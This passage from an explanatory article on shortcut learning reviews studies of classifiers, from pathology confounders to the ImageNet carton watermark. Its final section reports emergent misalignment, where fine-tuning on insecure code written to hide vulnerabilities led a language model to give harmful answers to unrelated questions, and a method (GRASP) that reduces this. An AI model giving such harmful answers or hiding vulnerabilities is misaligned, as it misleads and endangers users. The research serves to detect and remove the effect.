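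Looking at all four cells separates these cases. Write $z_{ij}$ for the log-odds of X, where $i$ is $+$ for Spanish and $-$ for English, and $j$ is $+$ for code and $-$ for prose. If each cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, then

$$z_{++} - z_{+-} - z_{-+} + z_{--} = 0.$$

Statisticians call the left-hand side an interaction. The following log-odds are invented for illustration:

| Classifier | Spanish code | Spanish prose | English code | English prose | Interaction |
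|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly language, some format | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| X only for Spanish code | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 8 |
| Always Y | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The classifier that always answers Y also has no interaction, but it gets Spanish code wrong. A small interaction is weak evidence that a classifier uses the cues jointly, because log-odds often level off when a classifier is already confident.

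### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

Researchers can also test the intended cue with no competing cue present. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained networks to separate pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, such as frogs and ships. They added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. One version was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one category and blue for the other. Another was a faint noise pattern across the whole image.

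They then made three test sets from the same photographs. Each image had its own category's mark in the congruent set, the other category's mark in the incongruent set, and no mark in the neutral set. After ordinary training, the networks did very well on congruent images and poorly on incongruent ones. They still recognised neutral images well, so they had learned what the objects looked like, but the mark often overrode that knowledge.

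With several categories, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Shortcut removed | Shortcut contradicts the intended cue |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both cues, follows the shortcut | Mostly correct | Gives the shortcut's label |
| Never learned the intended cue | Near chance | Gives the shortcut's label |
| Confused by the new pairing | Mostly correct | Scattered errors |
| Needs both cues together | Scattered errors | Scattered errors |

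The neutral set is also useful for judging a remedy. Dagaev and colleagues first trained a very small network, then gave each training image the weight

$$w = 1 - p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the small network assigned to the correct label. The small network could learn the marks but little else, so the marked images counted for less when the researchers trained the large network. Its accuracy was then similarly high on all three test sets. When the weights came from a network as large as the final one, accuracy on neutral images fell, because that network had also mastered many unmarked images.

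Removing a cue can itself make an image unfamiliar. In a fully ambiguous training set, every example has both cues, so an example with only one is a new kind of input. The neutral images avoided this problem because 70% of the training images also had no mark.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers repainted Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 categories, giving each category its own painting style. A network trained on the repainted images classified 88.0% of new ones correctly but only 0.5% of ordinary photographs, which is chance. This result is consistent with complete reliance on style, but the change in appearance may also explain much of the failure. A network trained on ordinary photographs had no style shortcut to learn, yet its accuracy fell from 41.4% on ordinary photographs to 2.2% on the repainted ones.

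The same check on handwritten digits gave a clearer result. A network trained on ordinary digits classified 96.9% of coloured ones correctly, while a network trained on digits whose colours matched their labels classified only 38.4% of ordinary ones correctly. Colouring the digits did little to make them harder to recognise, so the second network more likely failed because it relied on colour.

### Reliance without failure

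A classifier can also rely completely on a shortcut and still do well on a test. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The label $Y$, the intended cue $Z$ and the shortcut $S$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The cues match the label with probabilities

$$P(Z = Y) = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}, \qquad P(S = Y) = \frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

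and they make their errors independently. The value of $\gamma$ is the same everywhere, but $\rho$ can differ between training and test. If $\rho$ is negative, the shortcut usually indicates the wrong label.

The classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and it answers with the sign of

$$w_Z Z + w_S S.$$

Suppose first that the intended cue is perfect ($\gamma = 1$) and the shortcut is a useful but imperfect guide in training ($0 < \rho_{\text{train}} < 1$). Li proves that

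$$0 < w_S < w_Z.$$

The classifier gives the shortcut some weight, which makes it less confident when the cues disagree but never changes its answer. Its accuracy is 100% on every test, including one where the shortcut is always wrong. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't always cause errors, even when the classifier gives the shortcut positive weight.

When the intended cue is imperfect and $\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma$, the shortcut gets the larger weight and decides every answer. Compared with a classifier that follows the intended cue, the error rate on the test changes by

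$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

For example, let $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$. The intended cue is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training, so the classifier follows the shortcut. Its error then depends on the test:

| Error rate | Training | Test with $\rho = 0.70$ | Test with $\rho = -0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier, follows the shortcut | 10% | 15% | 65% |
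| Classifier that follows the intended cue | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The same learned classifier does better than one that follows the intended cue in the first test, and worse than guessing in the second. A developer who looked only at error rates would notice the shortcut in the second test but not the first. Checking which cue the answers follow when $Z$ and $S$ disagree would reveal it in both.

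The model is of little use when the training data is fully ambiguous. If both cues predict the label perfectly in training, their weights are equal, because both cues take the same two values and neither is more available. The score is then zero on every unseen combination.

### Holding a confounder fixed in cancer slides

Researchers can't choose which properties occur together in a tumour the way they can choose a digit and its background. Networks can predict some genetic properties of a tumour from images of stained tissue, which could reduce the need for expensive genetic tests. One target is a mutation in the gene BRAF, which matters for the choice of treatment. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair that tends to change how the tissue looks. A network trained to detect the mutation could therefore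 learn to detect MSI instead.

MSI is a confounder here, meaning a property associated with the target that can account for the network's success. Researchers can control for it by testing the network only on tumours with MSI, or only on tumours without it. Within either group, MSI status can't help distinguish mutated tumours from the rest.

Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues did this for several confounders, using more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), accuracy fell substantially within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that performance in predicting MSI itself also fell when the researchers grouped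 colorectal tumours by other linked molecular features.

For some tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for predictions from tumour grade alone. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. The networks therefore added little to what pathologists already record, but this doesn't show that they relied on grade, because two predictors can be about equally accurate for different reasons. The drop within groups is better evidence that they did.

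Studies of this kind often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mutated tumour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmutated one, with ties counting as half. An invented example shows how misleading an overall figure can be. Suppose that 60% of mutated tumours and 10% of unmutated ones have MSI. A perfect MSI detector that knows nothing else about BRAF would have an AUROC of

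$$0.6 \times 0.9 + \frac{1}{2}\left(0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9\right) = 0.75.$$

Within each MSI group, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The two properties call for different treatments. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that a model with a high overall AUROC could still misguide treatment by confusing the two.

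In *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 731 patients to predict many genetic properties at once, and tested it on 645 others. They divided patients by BRAF mutation and MSI, which gives the same kind of grid as the Spanish code and English prose. The network's overall AUROC for BRAF was 0.78. Its BRAF scores followed its MSI scores, so they tended to be right for mutated tumours with MSI and unmutated tumours without it, and wrong in the other two cells. Removing MSI from the training targets hardly changed the AUROC for BRAF (from 0.83 to 0.82 in one group of patients), so the network did not need MSI labels to learn the appearance associated with MSI.

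The network might have followed MSI because BRAF mutations have no visible effect of their own. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (Niehues, Quirke and colleagues, 2023) provides a control for this. Its best image model had an AUROC of 0.82 for BRAF overall. A model trained and tested only on tumours with MSI scored 0.73, and one trained and tested only on tumours without MSI scored 0.66. These models therefore found some sign of the mutation that MSI status could not explain. The lower scores don't measure exactly how much the full model relied on MSI, because the restricted models also had fewer patients to learn from, especially the one for tumours with MSI.

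It is debatable whether MSI counts as a shortcut. Gustav and colleagues regard the appearance associated with it as part of a shared phenotype (the visible result of several linked genetic changes) rather than a mere confounder. The biology gives this view some support. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, explains that BRAF mutations frequently drive widespread methylation, chemical marks on DNA that can switch genes off. If these marks switch off a DNA repair gene, MSI can follow, so the appearance of MSI may be an indirect effect of the mutation. This makes it a reasonable cue for a first screening, but it is a poor basis for choosing a drug that targets BRAF, because tumours can have MSI without a BRAF mutation, or the reverse.

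### Partial correlations and rare cells

The tumour training labels don't fit both cues equally well, because there are counterexamples to MSI: some mutated tumours lack it and some unmutated ones have it. If a network still follows MSI, then MSI may be easier to see, the visible signs of the mutation may be too unreliable to be useful, or there may be too few counterexamples. A fully ambiguous training set with a control for each cue could separate these causes, but natural data usually can't.

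The mismatched cells are also often small. Among the test patients without MSI, Gustav and colleagues had 298 with a mutation in the gene TP53, but only 39 with one in BRAF, nine in ZNRF3 and three in BMPR2. If a classifier gets about half of $n$ cases right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

That is 6 percentage points for 298 cases, 16 for 39 and 33 for nine. The formula is not very reliable for three cases. For the rarest mutations, a network that always followed MSI would be hard to tell from one that did so only half the time. Adding patients helps slowly, because most of them fall into the common cells.

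Tumours with a rare combination of labels may also differ from the others in ways that nobody controlled for. Pathologists who reviewed the images for Gustav and colleagues identified tumour budding (small clusters of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge) as a possible sign of BRAF mutations, particularly in tumours without MSI. If the mutation looks different in those tumours, a network that learned its usual appearance could miss it there even if the network doesn't use MSI at all.

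## Cues that nobody put on the list

A test on unseen combinations ranks only the cues that its designer varied. In the Spanish and English example, those cues are language and format. But code also has more line breaks than prose, and a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose could count them instead. It would label English code X and Spanish prose Y, just as a classifier that recognises code would, so the researchers would conclude that it had learned format.

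If a classifier follows an unlisted cue perfectly, its accuracy when scored by format equals the share of test passages in which that cue agrees with format. A score of 95% could therefore come from a classifier that recognises code but gets 5% of passages wrong, or from one that counts line breaks without error in a test where line breaks match format 95% of the time. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to add line breaks to the list and collect passages where line breaks and format disagree, such as poems and code written on a single line.

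A classifier that follows an unlisted cue which varies independently of both listed cues scores about 50% by language and 50% by format on the unseen cells, the same as one that guesses. Only its high accuracy on the training cells suggests that a cue is missing from the list. This may be the case with the unexplained accuracy on UTKFace. There is no such sign when the results are wrongly attributed to a listed cue.

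### The cost of a longer list

The obvious remedy is a longer list, but the number of combinations grows very fast. The 37 text cues in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* form only 666 pairs, but with two values each they have

$$2^{37} \approx 137 \text{ billion full combinations}.$$

A complete test with ten passages per combination would need about 1.4 trillion passages, each labeled for 37 cues. A 38th cue would add only 37 pairs of cues but would double the number of full combinations.

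Testing every pair of cues takes 2,664 cells, four per pair, while testing every group of three would take 62,160. Pairs are enough if each cue has roughly the same strength whatever it competes with, and the rating's success suggests that this is mostly true. A new cue might then need only a few contests against cues of known strength. However, pairwise contests can miss a cue that matters only in combination with others, and running more of them gives no information about a cue that is not on the list.

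### Two planted shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when training data contain two shortcuts and the developer deals with only one. They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The two shortcuts are the background and the second object. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country ones include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country ones include cows, horses and sheep.

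In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore matched in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%, which is 20 images. The test set contained all the combinations equally often.

A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had an accuracy of 97.6% when the researchers weighted the combinations as in training. It still usually recognised the car when one cue was misleading. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual and 11.2 points lower when only the object was. When both were unusual, it was 69.2 points lower, at 28.4%, which is far worse than guessing.

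These figures show how much an unlisted cue can distort a test. Suppose that a designer had thought of the background but not the object, and measured accuracy on unusual backgrounds. If the objects still matched the cars 95% of the time, the result would be

$$0.95 \times 82.3\% + 0.05 \times 28.4\% \approx 80\%.$$

If the objects matched only half the time, it would be about 55%. The same network would look fairly robust to backgrounds in the first test and close to useless in the second, and the designer would not know why.

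Li and colleagues then tried methods that use labels for the shortcuts. One discards training images until every combination of the labeled properties is equally common.

| Training images | Accuracy, weighted as in training | Change with unusual background | Change with unusual object | Change with both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
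| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing by one shortcut removed the network's reliance on it but more than tripled its reliance on the other shortcut, measured by the loss of accuracy. Three other methods that used labels for only one shortcut also increased reliance on the unlabeled one, by factors of 1.2 to 2.4.

The small amount of data left after balancing probably explains part of the result. Only 5% of the images have an unusual background, so balancing by background leaves about 800 of the 8,000. In those 800, the object still matches the car 95% of the time, and the network has far fewer cars to learn from. Balancing by both background and object leaves about 80 images, which would explain the low overall accuracy. Each further shortcut of this strength would cut the data by another factor of ten, so a long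 list makes training harder as well as testing.

The comparison with Whac-A-Mole, the game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up, is fair for individual cues, but the networks did not get worse in every respect. Balancing by background raised accuracy from 28% to 57% on images where both cues were unusual, but lowered it from 86% to 56% on images where only the object was unusual. Images of the first kind are very rare, and those of the second kind are 19 times as common.

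Some methods try to infer the shortcut without labels. One trains a network briefly, assumes that its mistakes are the images where the shortcut fails, and gives those images more weight when training the final network. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of test images and the object in 60.6%. Using the mistakes from this pass reduced the accuracy loss from unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the loss from unusual objects to 13.3. After a second pass, the network followed both cues about equally. Using the mistakes from that pass instead increased the loss from backgrounds to 23.3 points and reduced the loss from objects to 5.3. A developer who didn't know about both shortcuts would not have known which pass to choose.

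Li and colleagues' method brought all three losses below 6 points. It trains a separate output layer for each shortcut, on images where that shortcut has been swapped, and learns which layers to rely on for a given image. It needs no shortcut labels, but a person has to name the shortcuts first. The researchers acknowledge that it could increase reliance on an unnamed shortcut.

### The watermark on the cartons

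The same researchers also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. One of the ImageNet categories is "carton" (a cardboard box). Many of the carton photographs in the training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has this watermark. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy across all categories.

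Li and colleagues do not explain what first led them to the cartons. Their first evidence was the low accuracy, together with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. The maps highlighted the watermark in the training photographs, but this was not conclusive. The watermark lies on top of the box, so a network that recognised the box would produce a similar map. The researchers suggest that this overlap may be why earlier studies missed the shortcut.

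To test this suspicion, they printed a semi-transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, across every photograph in the validation set. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all categories fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The model classified some photographs of birds and sharks as cartons.

The rise in carton accuracy is better evidence than the 26.7-point fall. Writing across a photograph hides part of the object, which could lower accuracy for any network but should not make a box easier to recognise. The average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the fall probably had other causes. The set has only 50 photographs per category, so the rise in carton accuracy corresponds to 20 more cartons recognised.

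The effect appeared in all 19 models in the main comparison, with an average rise of 26.7 points for cartons. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet but still showed a rise of 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of captioned web images on which some versions of CLIP were trained. The shortcut therefore seems to come from how sellers present cartons online, and a much larger dataset did not remove it.

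The watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons even when its wording was changed. Accuracy rose by 22 points with the Chinese characters for the numbers one to six, and by 8 points with the English word "shortcut". The effect was strongest for dense characters like those on the original photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues had trained networks on repainted photographs to make them rely on shape, but this training did not help with the watermark. A ResNet-50 trained that way gained 52 points on watermarked cartons, compared with 40 for the ordinary one. Repainting preserves the outlines of the writing and sometimes makes them clearer. The experiments on shape and texture did not include the watermark as a cue, so this network looked like a success in them.

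### Traces of the camera

Networks can often detect which company made the camera that took a photograph. People generally cannot see this cue, though they can see a watermark once someone points it out. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into activations for other programs to use. They trained linear probes to identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera, a task where guessing is right 11% of the time. They covered the central 95% of each image to stop the probes from using the subject of the photograph. The probes' accuracy still exceeded 20% for every encoder trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, and 30% for some of them.

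This shows only that the encoders store the information. To test whether it affects what they do, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same scene by comparing activations. Encoders did worse when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder's accuracy fell from almost perfect to below 85%. Its activations were sometimes more alike for two different scenes taken with similar cameras than for the same scene taken with different ones.

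In August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*. Different subjects tend to go with different camera settings. In LAION, for example, photographs with captions about football were taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Traces of the settings in the pixels can therefore help a network predict the caption or category.

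To test this explanation, the researchers re-saved every ImageNet photograph with one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They randomly assigned a setting to each category and varied the share of its photographs that used that setting, while the rest got a random one. With 1,000 categories, about 45 share each setting, so compression could narrow down the category but not determine it. When setting and category were unrelated, a probe on a ResNet-50 identified the compression setting barely better than chance. As the correlation grew, the probe improved and compression interfered more with the network's predictions of what the photographs showed. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original photographs and rose on photographs compressed by the same scheme as in training. The camera's manufacturer also became easier to decode, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

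The effect is smaller in ordinary training. A probe on a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet identified the camera manufacturer 23.8% of the time, and the model's success at finding the matching scene varied by 3.5 points depending on which type of camera took the wrong photographs. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training reduced these figures to 21.4% and 1.6 points, but also lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point.

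Stojnić and colleagues also trained an extra layer to remove traces of JPEG compression from a network's activations, and the layer reduced the network's sensitivity to the camera too. They say this contradicts the finding of Li and colleagues that suppressing one shortcut strengthens others. Both results can hold if compression and camera leave similar traces in the fine detail of an image, because removing one kind of trace would then remove some of the other. A cow and its background don't overlap in this way, so a network that loses one can still use the other. A developer who suppresses a listed shortcut therefore can't assume that the unlisted ones will become either weaker or stronger.

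These studies show two ways a list made by looking at the data can be incomplete. People could see the watermark for years without noticing that it mattered, and they could not have found the compression settings by looking. Knowing how the data were made can help with the second problem, because cameras often record their settings in the image file. But these records are often missing, and only about 40 million of the roughly two billion images in one version of LAION still have them.

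### What a list makes possible

The same studies also provide the best argument for choosing cues by hand. Stojnić and colleagues could show that a correlation with compression makes networks sensitive to it because they set the correlation themselves. In natural photographs, compression may vary with the website, the subject and the age of the image, and a difference between networks could come from any of these. Hermann and colleagues could separate availability from predictivity only because they specified both cues and could change one property at a time.

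A fixed cue also lets researchers compare models. Li and colleagues put the same watermark on the same photographs for every model and found that accuracy fell by 26.7 points in one and 3.1 in another. A method that returns a different set of suspicious cues for each model doesn't directly show which model relies more on shortcuts.

Researchers need known shortcuts to evaluate methods for discovering unknown ones. Cohen et al. (2025), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, alter an image to change one classifier's answer, then give the altered image to other classifiers to see whether their answers change too. If they do, the classifiers may be using the same cue. To test the method, the researchers deliberately created false correlations and confirmed that it detected them.

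Researchers can check a cue they didn't anticipate by changing it and seeing whether the answers change, as Li and colleagues did with the watermark. This doesn't measure how many shortcuts a method missed. Measuring that requires data whose shortcuts are already known, and a method that finds those may still miss subtler ones. *SHIFT*, for example, is a method for removing unwanted features from a language model's computation. Its developers tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies in which gender can serve as a shortcut for profession. In the LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, other researchers argue that this task is too simple to validate the method, though they do not conclude that the method is bad. Li and colleagues raise a related concern about tests of shortcut detection that contain only one shortcut, because real data often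 contain several.

Researchers therefore need hand-picked cues to measure reliance and to test discovery methods, but they cannot use them to show that a list of cues is complete. Hermann and colleagues end their paper by calling for methods that automatically discover further shortcuts.

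## Discovery without a list, from disagreeing classifiers to network internals

One way to find a shortcut that nobody listed is to check which pixels produced each answer. A person can study a few dozen heat maps, which mark how much each pixel contributed, but not the thousands that a whole dataset would need. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated most of the sorting. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

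They made the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, and each unit $j$ passes its share $R_j$ of the score to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. If a unit with a share of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixels' shares therefore add up to the original score.

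The researchers computed a heat map for every image in a category, shrank the maps to the same small size and clustered them by similarity. The clustering also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two of them indicates that the maps fall into well-separated groups. A person then looks at the groups.

They applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and to an older kind of image classifier, not a deep network. The horse photographs fell into four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it used a source tag, a small copyright notice that appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tag probably produced two groups because one contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, which put the tag in different places on the shrunken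 maps.

A heat map only suggests that a classifier relies on a cue, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also changed the photographs. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident in the label "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network fine-tuned on the same photographs.

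The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, but the clustering also found a cue they had missed when inspecting heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. The deep network accepted only square images, so they had padded the edges of the others. On aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

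The method works best when a shortcut occupies its own part of the image and appears in only some of the photographs. The watermark on the ImageNet cartons lies on top of the box, and JPEG compression affects the whole picture, so neither would necessarily form a separate group. If every horse photograph had a tag, there might be only one group, and a person would have to notice that its heat maps highlighted the tag instead of the horse.

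### Classifiers trained to disagree

A different approach is to train several classifiers that all fit the ambiguous labels but give different answers elsewhere. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with one network that has several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a classifier. Besides the labeled training set, the method needs unlabeled examples that include the unseen combinations. Training minimises

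$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term makes every head $f_i$ fit the training labels. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled examples, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's and is zero when they are independent. The third term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, such as half X and half Y. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

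The grid of Spanish code and English prose shows why two heads can settle on different cues. Suppose the unlabeled passages come from all four cells in equal numbers. The training labels force both heads to answer X on Spanish code and Y on English prose, so they can differ only on Spanish prose and English code. If each head treats all the passages in a cell alike, the possible pairs include these:

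| First head answers X to | Second head answers X to | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 1 bit |
| Spanish | Only Spanish code | 0.31 bits |
| Only Spanish code | Everything except English prose | 0.12 bits |
| Spanish | Code | 0 bits |

Only a language head paired with a code head reaches zero. Half of the Spanish passages are code and half are prose, so knowing that the language head answered X doesn't help predict the code head's answer. The heads in the third row also disagree on every unseen passage, so a loss that only counted disagreements would score them equally well. The third term of the loss also penalizes them, because one answers X to a quarter of the passages and the other to three quarters.

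The calculation depends on the mix of unlabeled passages. If nine tenths of them came from the two training cells, a language head and a code head would agree on nine tenths of the passages, and the loss would penalise that agreement. The loss also doesn't require a head to follow a cue that a person would recognise. In a test with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads, each limited to one straight boundary, and the boundaries covered the whole range of angles that fit the labels. Adding heads therefore doesn't necessarily produce more distinct cues.

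To choose between the heads, someone labels a few of the examples on which they disagree most. A single passage of Spanish prose labeled Y would favor the code head. These labels and the unlabeled combinations provide the kind of outside information that Mucsányi and colleagues argue the diagonal data cannot supply.

The researchers tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training photograph. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst was 82.4% with two disagreeing heads and 34.8% with an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better network from the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the benefit depended on training the heads to disagree. The researchers also trained classifiers on the stacked digits and photographs that Shah and colleagues had used,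 then tested them on images in which the digit and the photograph were unrelated. The method was right more than 75% of the time when the photograph determined the correct answer, while the other methods did no better than guessing. Heat maps for one example showed one head using the digit and the other using the photograph.

The results were more mixed on the original CelebA data, where the correlation is only partial. The method scored 55.0% on the worst group. A competing method that gives more weight to an early network's mistakes scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

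When two accurate heads disagree, the training data contain at least two rules that the network can learn, and each head relies on one of them. The disagreement doesn't show which rule an ordinary classifier would follow. It also doesn't show what the cues are, so a person has to work them out from heat maps or from the examples on which the heads disagree.

### Generating the missing combinations

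Unlabeled examples of the unseen combinations can be hard to collect. In their follow-up to the card-sorting test, Scimeca and colleagues tried to generate them with a diffusion model trained only on the diagonal images. The generated images included shapes in colours they never had in training. Early in training, the model produced many new combinations but poor pictures, and after long training it reproduced the original combinations almost exactly. The researchers looked for an intermediate stage of training.

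They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to fit the diagonal labels but disagree on 3,000 generated images. They tried five measures of disagreement, including one adapted from Lee and colleagues, and repeated the experiment with real images of the unseen combinations. Without the disagreement term, all 100 networks followed the same cue. The table shows the largest share of networks that moved to another cue under any of the five measures, and how accuracy on ordinary validation images changed.

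| Original cue | Moved away, real images | Moved away, generated images | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of symbols | 16% | 11% | 100% | 78–79% |
| Ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92% | 82% |
| Pale skin | 14% | 9% | 86% | 65% |

The paper's claim that this is sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts is much too strong. Most of the networks still followed the original cue, and the changes came with a large loss of accuracy. With the measure adapted from Lee and colleagues, which reduced accuracy less, only 6% of networks moved away from colour, 2% from ethnicity and none from pale skin. The researchers also tuned the strength of the disagreement term on real unseen combinations, the data the generated images were supposed to replace.

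Training on ambiguous labels doesn't require a list of cues, but the measurement of which cue a network learned does. Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to the listed cue that gave it the highest accuracy, even if the network had learned to rely on an unlisted cue.

### The strongest direction in a fine-tuning update

Researchers can also look for a shortcut in how training changed the weights. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training examples had come from a model told to hide the vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would, so they fit both writing insecure code and acting as a malicious character. When the same kind of code came with an educational purpose, fine-tuning did not produce the harmful answers.

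In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to separate two such cues without labels for either. They fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small update to add to them. Their method, GRASP, has three steps.

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way and save the update $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix.
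2. Find the strongest direction in each update. This is a pair of vectors, $v$ for the input pattern that the update amplifies most and $u$ for the output pattern it produces in response.
3. Discard the update and fine-tune again from the original model, removing that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top.$$

The second round of training can't easily build a new response along the blocked direction, but anything the original model already represented there stays. Other methods delete the direction from the activations, which can also remove information the model needs for the task.

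The strongest direction belongs to the unwanted cue only under certain assumptions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the malicious character pushes the weights the same way in every example, so its effects add up. The task is more varied, since insecure code includes injection attacks, buffer overflows and passwords written into programs, so its effects spread over many directions. They also assume that the character surprises the pretrained model more than the task does and therefore produces larger gradients. Write $u_S$ and $v_S$ for the true direction of the unwanted cue, $\alpha$ for its average strength, $m$ for the overall strength of the task and $r$ for the number of directions over which the task spreads. With enough examples, the match between the two directions satisfies approximately

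$$|u^\top u_S|\,|v^\top v_S| \geq 1 - \frac{2m}{\alpha\sqrt{r}},$$

where 1 is a perfect match. If the cue is twice as strong as the task and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.75. If they are equally strong and the task spreads over only four, the lower limit is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets. They fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights on 6,000 examples of insecure code. For the other two datasets, they used a model with 1.5 billion weights. One contained 7,049 conversations with subtly bad medical advice, and the other contained 3,407 Reddit posts about finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They then measured how the models answered questions unrelated to the task.

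| Training data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned share of coherent answers | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Insecure code on the task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | Misaligned share of coherent answers | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Match to the intended style of advice, out of 5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Finance posts | Political lean, from 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.473 | 0.397 |
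| | Substance of financial advice, out of 5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The coding result is the strongest. Counting incoherent answers as well, 59.1% of the model's answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning and none were after GRASP. The medical result rests on few cases, since 2.7% of the test's 800 answers is about 20 and 0.5% is about four. In the finance experiment, the original model had a political score of 0.336, so GRASP removed more than half of the shift to the right. But the original model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice worse.

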